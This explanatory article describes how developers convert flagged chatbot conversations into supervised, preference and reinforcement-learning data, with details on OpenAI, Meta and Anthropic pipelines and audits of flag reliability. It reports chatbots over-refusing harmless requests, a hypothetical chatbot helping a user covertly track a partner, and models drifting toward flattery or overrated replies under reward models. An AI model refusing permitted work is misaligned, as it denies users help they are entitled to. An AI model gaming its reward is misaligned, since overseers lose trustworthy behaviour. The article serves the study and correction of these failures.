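# Turning flagged chatbot conversations into refusal and corrected-response training data

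## How a flagged conversation becomes training data

Chatbots sometimes give instructions they should have withheld or refuse harmless requests. Developers find some of these failures in production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a released chatbot. They usually keep the conversation up to the bad reply and replace that reply with a better one. They then train the next version on many of these corrected conversations so that it will reply better in similar ones.

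The process starts with a flag, which marks a conversation or reply as possibly bad. A user can raise one by pressing a thumbs-down button. So can a reviewer at the company, or a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "harassment". A failure that none of them flags never reaches the training data. A person or another model then writes a better reply, and the choice of writer matters because the next model will imitate what they write.

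Developers also train on invented conversations, but these reflect what their writers expect users to ask. Xu, Ju and colleagues argued in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) that paid crowdworkers may pick different topics from the public. Real conversations contain the odd phrasings, slowly escalating requests and hostile users that the next version of the model will have to handle.

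### Training after pretraining

A language model begins with pretraining, in which a training program adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a pretrained model might follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with another about the capital of Germany.

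Post-training turns this text-continuer into a chatbot. According to *WildTrace* (2026), current recipes typically combine three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce target replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same conversation, one of them marked better. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies and receives a score for each. The order and number of stages vary a lot. Lambert describes several recent models whose developers first trained separate specialist models and then merged their skills into one. Developers can use a repaired conversation in any of the three methods, but it takes a different form in each.

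### From the flag to a finished reply

An invented user, Dana, asks a chatbot how location sharing between phones works and gets a correct explanation. She then writes that her boyfriend comes home later and later and that she worries about him. The chatbot suggests talking to him and adds that he can share his location from his own phone. In her third message, Dana asks how to turn on sharing herself that night while he is asleep, without his phone notifying him. The chatbot gives her the steps, including how to silence the notification. She asks whether she can also read his messages, and it explains how.

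A classifier that scans finished conversations flags the fourth reply. Before anyone reads the conversation, the developer should remove names, numbers and other identifying details. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for Meta's social chatbots in which privacy and safety filters run before any conversation reaches annotators or training.

A reviewer then triages the conversation, deciding whether the flag is right, how serious the failure is and what should follow. Some real failures call for a software fix or action against an account rather than training data. The reviewer may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that labels or grades conversations according to written instructions. These instructions can be long for sensitive subjects. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes detailed guides, which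 the company calls taxonomies. They define types of sensitive conversation and the wanted and unwanted replies to each.

The amount of triage work depends on the flags' precision, the share of flagged items that are true failures. Recall is the share of true failures that the flags catch. If a million conversations contain 1,000 true failures, and a classifier flags 2,000 conversations, 600 of them correctly, its precision is 600/2,000, or 30%, and its recall is 600/1,000, or 60%. Reviewers can discard the 1,400 false alarms, but they can't find the other 400 failures by reviewing flags, because those are scattered among 998,000 conversations that nobody has a reason to open, about one in every 2,500. A more sensitive classifier would catch more of them, but usually with more false alarms. Triage also provides an estimate of precision, but estimating recall requires someone to read unflagged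 conversations, because triage labels only the flagged ones, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

The reviewer agrees with the flag on Dana's conversation and must now choose where to cut it. The classifier marked the fourth reply, but the third was the first bad one. Cutting just before the third reply keeps Dana's first three messages and the two good replies between them. It drops everything later, including a fourth message that she might never have sent after a better answer. Cutting just before the fourth reply would instead teach the model how to recover after giving a bad answer. That is also worth teaching, and a developer could make one example of each. In other conversations, no turn stands out as the place to cut. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and scattered over several messages, so a reviewer who reads only the flagged message may cut in the wrong place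 or reject a correct flag.

### Refusal, safe completion or corrected answer

A hired annotator, a subject specialist or another language model then writes a response to replace the bad one. The first decision is what kind of reply to write.

A refusal is appropriate when the chatbot cannot safely meet even part of a request, or when the user has made a harmful purpose clear. If a man writes that his former wife has a court order against him and that he wants her new address, the replacement might read, "I can't help you find her. If you need to reach her about the children, your lawyer can pass on a message." A good refusal is specific to the conversation, but some developers have instead used canned replies, which are fixed or templated refusals reused across many conversations.

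A safe completion helps as far as the safety policy allows, instead of declining outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's models do this. They answer fully when a request is harmless, give high-level guidance without working detail when the content is restricted but not forbidden, and otherwise refuse and suggest an alternative. On illicit subjects, a reply must not materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A broad overview of how car thieves work is allowed, but if a user states a harmful intention, the model refuses to give even general information that the policy would normally permit.

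Dana's request calls for a safe completion, at least under a policy that allows location sharing but forbids hiding it. The new reply could be: "I can't help you hide this from him. He can turn on sharing from his own phone, and I can show you both where the setting is. If something about his behaviour frightens you, a domestic-abuse helpline can talk it through with you." A stricter policy might forbid helping with any request to touch another person's phone at night, and the same conversation would then get a refusal. The reply would be similar, since a refusal that offers alternatives is close to a safe completion.

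The third kind, a corrected answer, is used when the request doesn't call for caution and the old reply was wrong. The reply may have contained a false statement, or the chatbot may have refused for no good reason. For example, it might refuse to tell a mother how to find her own lost phone because the request involves tracking. The corrected answer gives her the steps for finding it.

That last failure is over-refusal, or false refusal: declining a request that should have been answered. Lambert reproduces a well-known example from 2023 in which a user wanted to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. The chatbot declined to help harm a process "or any other living being". A reviewer who replaces a flagged response with a refusal whenever in doubt creates training data that teaches the model to over-refuse.

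A second reader should check that the new reply follows the policy and addresses what the user asked before it is used. Annotators in Nie and colleagues' pipeline also always judged whether a reply was a false refusal and whether it was templated, meaning that it repeated a phrase found in many replies. An LLM judge can do part of the checking. Yuan and colleagues gave a judge model the text of the safety policy and used the model to filter out supervised examples with unsafe answers.

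### One conversation in three forms

The developer now has a history, an old reply and a new reply. In all three forms of training data, the history consists of Dana's first three messages and the two replies between them.

| Form | Replies stored with the history | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised example | The new reply | Makes the new reply more probable |
| Preference pair | The new reply, marked "chosen", and the old reply, marked "rejected" | Widens the gap between the two |
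| Reinforcement-learning prompt | None; the model writes several of its own | Makes the higher-scoring replies more probable |

**The supervised example.** Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the model is from the wanted behaviour. For a supervised example it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the history, $y$ is the new reply, and $T$ is its number of tokens. The reply's $t$-th token is $y_t$, and the tokens before it are $y_{<t}$. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to $y_t$ as the next token. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training changes the model most where the new reply differs from what the model would have written.

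The sum covers only the new reply. The earlier messages affect the predictions but add nothing to the loss. Engineers call this masking. Lambert describes two versions. One counts only the last reply, and the other counts every chatbot reply but not the user's messages. With repaired conversations, the second version can train the model on bad replies left in the history. A developer who had cut Dana's conversation at the fourth reply and then counted every reply would have trained the model to reproduce the third, including the silenced notice.

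**The preference pair.** A supervised example contains no trace of what went wrong. A preference pair keeps the bad reply as a warning. One use for such pairs is to train a reward model, a model that scores replies as people or a written policy would. Its loss for a single pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

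where $y_c$ is the chosen reply, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ the score that a reward model with weights $\phi$ gives to reply $y$ after history $x$. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a judge would prefer the chosen reply. If both replies get the same score, that probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If the new reply scores two points higher, the loss drops to about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss rises to about 2.13. Only the difference counts, so a pair carries no information about whether the chosen reply is good, only that it is better than the other.

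DPO uses the same pair to train the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model. In place of each score it puts a measure of how much more probable the reply has become during training:

$$m(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The loss then has the same shape as the reward model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(m(y_c) - m(y_r)\big)$$

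In the measure $m$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ is a number the developer sets to balance learning from the pairs against staying close to that copy. This loss also depends only on the difference between the two replies' values of $m$, so it can fall even as the new reply becomes less probable, if the old reply's probability falls faster. Lambert describes a variant that guards against this by adding a version of the supervised loss on the new reply.

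Preference pairs also become less useful as models change. Dana's old reply came from a model already on release, and if the model now in training would never write it, marking it as rejected teaches the new model little. Lambert therefore stresses preference data from the current family of models.

A **reinforcement-learning prompt** keeps only the history and drops both replies. The model writes several replies to Dana's third message, each reply gets a score, and training makes the better ones more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, decides which are better by comparing each reply's score with the rest of the group. The score can come from a reward model trained on pairs or from an LLM judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), some judges graded replies from 0 to 9.

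For safety-related prompts, Yuan and colleagues multiply two scores, $r = h \cdot s$. The first, $h$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures helpfulness, including the indirect help of a clear refusal with useful alternatives. The second, $s$, measures compliance with the safety policy, with 1 for full compliance and 0 for a severe violation. With invented scores, four replies to Dana might come out like this:

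| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for hidden tracking | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Declines to hide it, explains open sharing | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Explains open sharing, hints at how to silence the notice | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The average is 0.325. Training pushes the model away from the bare refusal, even though that reply broke no rule, and strongly towards the third reply. It also pushes the model slightly towards the fourth reply, which leaks part of what the policy forbids but still scores above the average. A harsher safety score for partial leaks would reverse that. Scoring models are imperfect, and a model in training can drift towards whatever they overrate, so developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

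All three forms treat the conversation history as fixed. That keeps training simple, and Nie and colleagues chose a fixed history for their reinforcement learning partly to avoid simulating whole conversations. But a better model might have answered Dana's second message differently, and she might then not have written the third.

### Mixing, testing and release

Repaired conversations make a poor training set on their own. Nearly every conversation about tracking phones would end in caution, and the model could learn to be cautious about phones. Developers therefore mix the repairs with other material. Nie and colleagues combined examples aimed at particular failures with general safety data, tool-use examples and the broad post-training data of the older model they started from. It also helps to include harmless conversations that resemble the repaired one, such as one about a couple who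 both want to share their locations, with a full answer as the target. Xu and colleagues instead paired harmless conversations with a canned refusal and trained the model not to give that refusal in those conversations.

Developers find the right proportion of corrected examples by trial, because the old behaviour survives if there are too few, while too many make the model refuse more harmless requests or get worse at unrelated tasks. Supervised fine-tuning also uses a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), which Lambert puts at 10 to 100 times smaller than in pretraining.

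The developer then tests the trained model on conversations that were not used in training. Dana's own conversation is useless for this, since a model that has memorised one reply may still fail when another user asks the same thing in other words. A reasonable test set includes new conversations of the flagged kind, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary tasks unrelated to safety. LLM judges grade many of the replies, and people deliberately attack the model (red-teaming). If the classifier that flagged Dana's conversation also grades the test, it will again miss the kinds of failure it missed in production traffic.

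If a model does well enough, the developer may first release it to a fraction of users. Nie and colleagues typically ran the new model on 10% of traffic for a week and compared it with the old model on another 10%. Their main measure was how much people used the chatbot, and such a comparison can miss a rare safety failure. After full release, the developer runs the flags over the new model's traffic and starts on the next batch of repairs.

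## What developers have disclosed about their pipelines

Companies have described only parts of this process publicly. In technical papers, engineers report what they did for one model or product, and their employer decides which results to publish. Privacy terms state what a company may do with conversations, which can be much more than it actually does. Companies don't choose what leaks, but leaked documents usually cover a small part of the work.

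### User reports and production traffic in GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early disclosure. Its system card, which covers the model's risks and OpenAI's countermeasures, describes two uses of real ChatGPT conversations.

To reduce false statements, OpenAI collected ChatGPT data "flagged by users as being not factual" and gathered additional labelled comparisons to train its reward models. This could mean that the flagged reply became the rejected half of a preference pair, or that OpenAI kept the user's question and asked labellers to compare new replies to it. Only the first method would train a reward model on the error the user saw. For errors about text supplied in the prompt, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate the comparison data.

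The other use concerned refusals. An early version of GPT-4 gave instructions it should have withheld, but it also declined to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. To correct both faults, OpenAI assembled a set of prompts, mainly from production traffic and with users' consent. Its models and human reviewers sorted the prompts into content categories by what users had asked for, so nobody needed to have flagged the replies. OpenAI added prompts from red-teamers, language models and other datasets.

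A copy of GPT-4 graded the replies of the model in training against human-written rubrics. It could classify a reply as a refusal in the wanted style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. The model in training earned reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. OpenAI's models also rewrote forbidden requests into harmless ones that stayed as close as possible to the originals, and the grader checked that GPT-4 did not refuse those. Most of this is reinforcement learning on real prompts, but OpenAI also used synthetic examples of the wanted refusal style in supervised fine-tuning.

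GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and it followed policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. OpenAI credited its combined safety measures, but GPT-4 was also a more capable model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the production prompts. OpenAI blamed some unwanted behaviour on vague instructions to labellers, and by its 2025 work on sensitive conversations it was writing detailed guides.

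### Fifteen versions of Meta's social chatbot

Nie and colleagues give a much fuller account of how they developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and produced 15 successive models between March 2024 and March 2025. They developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024, relying mostly on internal testing, and the other eight with traffic from the public. They aimed for engagement, measured by how regularly and how much people used the characters, so a "low-quality" reply in this pipeline can simply be a dull one.

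The engineers cut the traffic down in three phases because it was too large to use whole. In the first phase, filters removed conversations that failed privacy or safety checks. In the second, a model turned each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near one another, and the engineers discarded near-duplicates. In the third, they adjusted the sample to match either the real traffic or a chosen target. For example, at least 10% of the sample had to be first-turn conversations, and no single character could supply more than 3%.

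The safety filter in phase one makes the kind of repair that Dana's conversation went through less likely, because it removes conversations that a classifier recognises as unsafe instead of sending them to an annotator. Meta's examples of safe behaviour came largely from inside the company, where hired testers, researchers and content specialists tried out each version and gave feedback. Unnecessary refusals usually occur in harmless conversations, which pass the filter. Public traffic could therefore help train the model to refuse less, while training examples of what to refuse came mainly from other sources. The separation may not have been complete, because the engineers also added user data for particular failure modes as these came up.

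After curation, annotators see the character's description, the conversation so far and one or more candidate replies. They answer questions about the replies, rank them, or rewrite poor ones according to written guidelines. In a separate exercise, they mildly provoke the character and write a new reply if neither candidate fits its description. Meta changed the questions as new faults appeared but kept the two on false refusals and templated replies, because these were the most frequent failures. Its engineers also wrote a program to strip overused phrases, including templated refusals, from the training data, and such phrases appeared 60% less often in live traffic.

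Models wrote many of the replacement responses. For each selected user prompt, a model generated several candidates and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring candidate became a supervised training example if its score passed a threshold, a method called rejection sampling. The candidates could come from models with 405 billion parameters, although Meta deployed only models with 70 billion. Engineers rebuilt this dataset from recent traffic for each new version. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) on a small set of preference pairs to patch urgent safety and style problems.

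When a reward model picks the replies, its errors enter the training data or the training signal. In the twelfth version, the reward model preferred the new replies to the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. The engineers concluded that they had trained too hard against the reward model and set a 65% ceiling on the preference rate for later versions. The fourteenth version exceeded that ceiling, at 68.1%, and engagement rose.

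User flags played a limited role. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several user reactions, including a thumbs-down and written feedback. They used only the predictions that a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and only to help choose among candidate replies. They had found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is saying goodbye and flattering them, so a model trained directly on thumbs-ups would learn to flatter.

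Low reward-model scores also proved a poor way to find bad replies. Longer conversations scored lower regardless of quality, so a sample of the lowest-scoring prompts overrepresented role-play and romantic chats by a factor of four. The engineers switched to selecting prompts whose candidate replies varied most in score. A prompt that produces both good and bad replies is also more useful for reinforcement learning than one whose replies are all equally poor.

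Meta found that a model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic achieved 10.6% more engagement depth (use among people who used the characters at all) than a model trained on prompts from earlier versions. Old flagged conversations probably become less useful in the same way, although this test concerned engagement, and examples of a rare safety failure may stay useful for longer. In another experiment, Meta's engineers hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the chatbot was copying the style of its own earlier replies in the conversation history. A reviewer who replaces only the last reply leaves such habits in place, and Meta began to clean the histories too.

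### False refusals and the missing safety rate

Meta used an LLM judge to estimate how often each version wrongly refused. An appendix to the paper gives these percentages for replies to internal test prompts and to prompts from user traffic:

| Version | Internal prompts | User prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6 | not given |
| 5 | 29.0 | not given |
| 9 | 19.8 | 48.8 |
| 12 | 15.5 | 26.5 |
| 14 | 13.0 | 14.9 |
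| 15 | 14.6 | 20.4 |

The main text of the paper contradicts the appendix. In the main text, Nie and colleagues report that the rate of wrongful refusals fell from over 20% to under 5% on user traffic and settled at around 20% on internal prompts. They also report an overall improvement of 25.5% on internal prompts, which matches the relative drop from 19.6% to 14.6% in the appendix, so the appendix looks more reliable for those prompts. The user traffic figures cannot be checked this way. Both sets of figures show a decline, but their final rates for user traffic differ by a factor of four or more.

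Even the decline is hard to attribute to any one cause, because between versions the engineers changed the data, the reward models and, at one point, the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Rewritten refusals may account for much of the decline or very little of it.

A chatbot can also refuse less by becoming less careful, so refusal rates should be read alongside a measure of safety. Meta's system automatically blocks unsafe prompts and replies during a chat, and a new model has to pass automated tests and red-teaming before release. But the paper gives no rate of safety violations for any version, so readers can't tell whether the drop in refusals made the chatbot less safe. Its "instruction violation" rate, which fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth, counts replies that broke the instructions for a character.

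The clearest case of a repair from start to finish involves language rather than safety. Meta's chatbot often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. The engineers took failures from live traffic, built supervised examples and preference pairs from them, and collected extra pairs to correct a reward model that favoured English. On a hard test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. On a separate measure in the appendix, the share of replies in the right language rose from 62.1% in version 13 to 85.6% in version 15, so about one reply in seven was still in the wrong language. The two tests may define a failure differently, or the repair may have worked best on conversations like those it came from.

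### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media in September 2026, drew on leaked internal documents. It reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies. The documents show the contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and to stop presenting itself as human-like.

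Developers can use a rating or a critique to train a reward model or build a preference pair, but neither is a replacement response. Contractors can rate ordinary conversations as easily as reported ones, so this work doesn't have to start from a flag, which may be an advantage for finding sycophancy. A classifier built to find violence or harassment isn't designed to mark flattering replies, and a user who enjoys the flattery is unlikely to report it.

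The number of contractors alone is a poor guide to the quality of their labels. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of replies for engagement. A reward model trained on these comparisons predicted a randomly picked annotator's choice with about 60% accuracy, compared with 59% for an untrained model. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. Single ratings were good enough to learn from but too noisy to measure improvement. Judgements about sycophancy may be just as subjective, in which case OpenAI would need several contractors to read at least some conversations.

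The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before they read a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. A person who works with the prompts doubted that ChatGPT's users know about the practice. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court that the company collecting the data is responsible for informing users. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

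### What the terms allow for flagged and rated chats

OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. After an opt-out, the company stops using new conversations, except those in which the user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. That feedback includes the entire conversation, and OpenAI states on the feedback form that it may use the current chat to improve and train its models.

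Anthropic's rules for personal accounts have a similar exception for feedback and another for safety flags. Anthropic states in *Is my data used for model training?* that it may train on chats if the user allows it. If a user sends a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation, detaches it from the user's ID and may train its models on it. If a conversation is flagged for safety review, Anthropic may use it to improve how it detects violations of its usage policy and enforces the policy, including by training models for its Safeguards team.

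That last permission may not cover training Claude on corrected replies. A model for the Safeguards team could be a classifier that detects misuse, and training it would improve flagging without changing how Claude answers. A broader clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a third-party record of the company's terms, allows "model improvement" with flagged conversations even after an opt-out, for purposes that include AI safety research. That could cover teaching Claude a better refusal. Anthropic's terms thus leave some doubt about whether a classifier's flag alone lets it train Claude on a corrected version of an opted-out user's conversation. There is much less doubt when the user has given a thumbs-down.

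The storage periods also differ by the type of flag. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives these limits for personal accounts:

| Material | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Conversation flagged as violating the usage policy | 2 years |
| Safety classification scores for that conversation | 7 years |
| Data sent with a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or bug report | 5 years |
| De-identified chats from users who allow training | 5 years |
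| Chat that the user has deleted | 30 days |

Anthropic may keep material longer where the law requires it, to resolve disputes or to combat violations. Otherwise, it can keep the score for five years after deleting the conversation. It could then still count its old flags, but it would have no text to check them against or use to write a better reply. Anthropic keeps a conversation three years longer when a user gives it a thumbs-down than when a classifier flags it.

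Anthropic's users can also withdraw chats from future training by deleting them or turning off the training setting. Anthropic does not remove those chats from training runs already in progress or from finished models.

### What drops out before any flag

Business customers' data is another large exclusion. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business versions of ChatGPT or from its API, the interface through which other companies build the model into their own products. Anthropic has the same default for its commercial services, according to *Is my data used for training*, except for feedback and bug reports that customers choose to send. OpenAI's testing page for API customers shows a thumbs-down button for sharing a conversation only if the customer's organisation has enabled it. On personal accounts, both companies also exclude chats started in a private mode ("temporary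 chats" at OpenAI and "incognito chats" at Anthropic).

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has a million conversations, of which 1,000 contain a failure. Business customers account for 300,000 conversations, temporary chats for 100,000 and users who have opted out for 200,000, which leaves 400,000 that the developer can train on freely. If failures are equally common everywhere, these 400,000 contain 400 failures. A classifier that catches 60% of them finds 240 to repair. Its recall looks like 60% to the developer's training team, but the team receives only 24% of all the failures that occurred.

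The excluded conversations will also contain different kinds of failures from the rest. A company that has built a customer-service agent on the API sees faults that rarely occur in personal chats. People may choose a temporary chat for the subjects that embarrass them most, such as sex or illness, which a chatbot often needs to handle with care. Better classifiers can't make up for this loss, because the developer lacks permission to train on these conversations whether or not it can find the failures in them.

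The exceptions for feedback let developers use some of these conversations. From a user who has opted out, a developer may get only the one chat that ended in a thumbs-down. It would then have a failure to correct, without any harmless conversations from the same user for comparison.

A developer can sometimes learn from traffic that it is not allowed to train on. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it investigated anomalies in API traffic to find new types of abuse and improve its policies. Staff who discover a failure this way could invent a conversation with the same fault and train on that instead. The invented conversation protects the customer's data but is less realistic than the original.

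### Counts and shares that the documents leave out

None of these documents states how many conversations are flagged by classifiers, users and reviewers, what share of those become training examples, or how much of the training mix those examples make up. OpenAI declined to describe how it built the datasets for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Nie and colleagues tuned their data mix carefully but published no ratio, and their paper gives the proportion of filtered traffic they kept only as the letter *p*.

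Even a count of repaired conversations would be of little use without the size of the whole fine-tuning set. 5,000 repaired conversations would make up half of a set of 10,000 examples but only 0.5% of a set of one million, and in either case a company could truthfully say that it trains on flagged conversations.

The share of flagged conversations that developers turn into training examples would also be informative, but only alongside the reasons for rejecting the rest. If a developer used 3 of every 100, most of the flags might have been false alarms. The flags might also have been right, with the developer fixing the failures in software or its reviewers running out of time.

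## How reliable the flags are: audits of user reports and classifiers

A flag is a reason to read a conversation, but it doesn't prove that the reply was bad. Users press thumbs-down on correct answers they dislike, and a classifier that catches conversations like Dana's may also flag one about a couple who both want to share their locations. If a developer skips triage and treats every flag as a label, some preference pairs will have a good reply as the rejected half and a more cautious one as the preferred half, which teaches the model to avoid good answers.

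A reviewer triaging a flag needs to determine whether it is correct, which part of the system caused the failure, and whether other users would want the same change. Few developers have published how often their flags pass such a review. The most complete public audit covers a chatbot from 2022, and later studies have examined parts of the problem in newer models.

### Users' reports about BlenderBot 3

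In August 2022, Meta put a research chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could choose a reason from a short list and add a comment (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022).

Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users had rated about 4% of the chatbot's replies, with roughly equal numbers of thumbs up and down. To check these ratings, the researchers had three crowdworkers judge each reply in a large sample as good or bad, and took the majority view.

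| User's rating | Replies | Replies re-judged | Rated good by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 2,272 | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 21,584 | 1,495 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 26,747 | 1,515 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, "other" | 5,195 | 1,390 | 70.5% |
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 6,207 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 2,965 | 89.7% |

The flags were informative. Crowdworkers rated 54.2% of the replies that users had marked "inappropriate" as bad, compared with 17.5% of the replies that users had not rated. But a developer who replaced every "inappropriate" reply with a refusal would have replaced a good reply nearly half the time. The flag's precision may be even lower, because the 54.2% includes replies that crowdworkers considered bad for other reasons, such as making no sense.

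Crowdworkers can also be wrong, since they read a stranger's conversation and may not see why a remark hurt the person who received it. Xu and colleagues attribute the high disagreement to the general difficulty of judging conversation. BlenderBot deliberately changed the subject when its safety classifier judged a reply or a user's message to be unsafe, which may explain some of the "off topic" reports.

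Hostile users are another possible source of bad flags. Xu and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the people who talked to BlenderBot were adversarial or sent toxic messages. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. Under this cut-off, 26% of conversations count as adversarial, while 47% would under a cut-off of 1%. A sincere conversation about a sensitive subject could also be counted as adversarial.

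Flags in adversarial conversations were only somewhat less reliable than those in other conversations. Crowdworkers rated 50.0% of the replies flagged "inappropriate" in adversarial conversations as good, compared with 44.0% in the others. Most of the doubtful flags therefore came from ordinary conversations, where mistakes and differences of taste are the more likely causes.

### Training on unchecked reports

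Noisy labels can still be useful in bulk, since random errors partly cancel out. Xu and colleagues tested this by training reward models on labels from different sources to classify replies as good or bad. They measured accuracy on conversation turns where all three crowdworkers agreed.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' thumbs up and down | 80.7% |
| The same, after removing unreliable users | 82.0% |
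| Crowdworkers | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers and the filtered user feedback | 89.2% |

The researchers had 94,428 ratings from users and 22,928 labels from crowdworkers. In a further comparison, 1,931 crowdworker labels gave 82.5% accuracy, higher than all the raw user feedback gave, though that set was about forty times as large. Adding the user feedback raised accuracy to 83.8%. With 7,724 crowdworker labels, adding it no longer helped.

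The test favours the crowdworkers because other crowdworkers decided what counted as correct. If users objected to faults that crowdworkers tend to overlook, a model that had learned to spot those faults would score lower. The test also left out every reply on which the three judges disagreed. The real gap is probably smaller than eight points, but a developer with a limited budget would still do better to check a few thousand flags than to train on a hundred thousand unchecked ones.

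### Filtering out unreliable users

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues developed the filter behind the 82.0% figure. They reasoned that a person who gives one false label will probably give more, so a developer should judge a label partly by the same person's other labels.

The filter splits the labelled examples into several parts and predicts the labels in each part using a model trained on the others. If a user's labels differ from these predictions too often, the filter discards everything from that user. A stricter version also discards any label from the remaining users that differs from its prediction.

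A softer version gives each label a score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the user's label for example $x$, and $g(x)$ is the average of that probability over the user's other labels. The developer chooses the weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1. Suppose Priya and Tom both mark the same reply as bad, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.3. The model's probabilities for their other labels average 0.8 for Priya and 0.2 for Tom. With $\alpha = 0.5$, Priya's label scores 0.55 and Tom's scores 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.4 keeps only Priya's.

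Ju and colleagues tested the filters on a small artificial problem with 200 messages and about ten per user. Half the users were simulated trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A safety classifier trained on all the labels made errors on 31% of test messages. The stricter filter cut that to 12%, compared with 8% when the trolls were known and all their data was removed. When every user was honest, the same filter raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

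The filter did this even though only 54% of the messages it removed were trolling. It failed against trolls who sent only subtly unsafe messages and always labelled them safe, where the error rate was 21% without the filter and 28% with it. Ju and colleagues suggest that the model had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from.

On real feedback the benefit was much smaller, a rise from 80.7% to 82.0%. The artificial test had far more trolls, and they were far more blatant. If most wrong flags come from sincere people who disagree, there are fewer trolls to remove.

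This kind of filter can also remove the most useful users. A nurse who flags confident medical errors will often disagree with a model that can't detect them, so her record will look much like a troll's. A reviewer should therefore read some of the discarded flags. The method also requires the developer to know which ratings came from the same person. Anthropic detaches rated conversations from the user's ID, so it would have to filter by user before that step or keep some other link between the ratings.

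### Classifiers and rare failures

BlenderBot's safety classifier was also less reliable on real traffic than on its usual tests. Xu and colleagues scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. The classifier scored between 80 and 94 on four public datasets of the kind it had trained on, but only 51 on the labelled BlenderBot conversations. The lower score somewhat understates its performance, because it had already blocked the unsafe replies it detected, and those left in the conversations were the ones it had missed.

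Retraining the classifier on labelled conversations from the deployment raised its score on deployment traffic to 98. Its score fell from 86 to 79 on one of the four public datasets, a set of deliberately difficult messages, although Xu and colleagues write that performance on the public datasets was unaffected. An updated classifier can therefore miss some failures that the old one caught.

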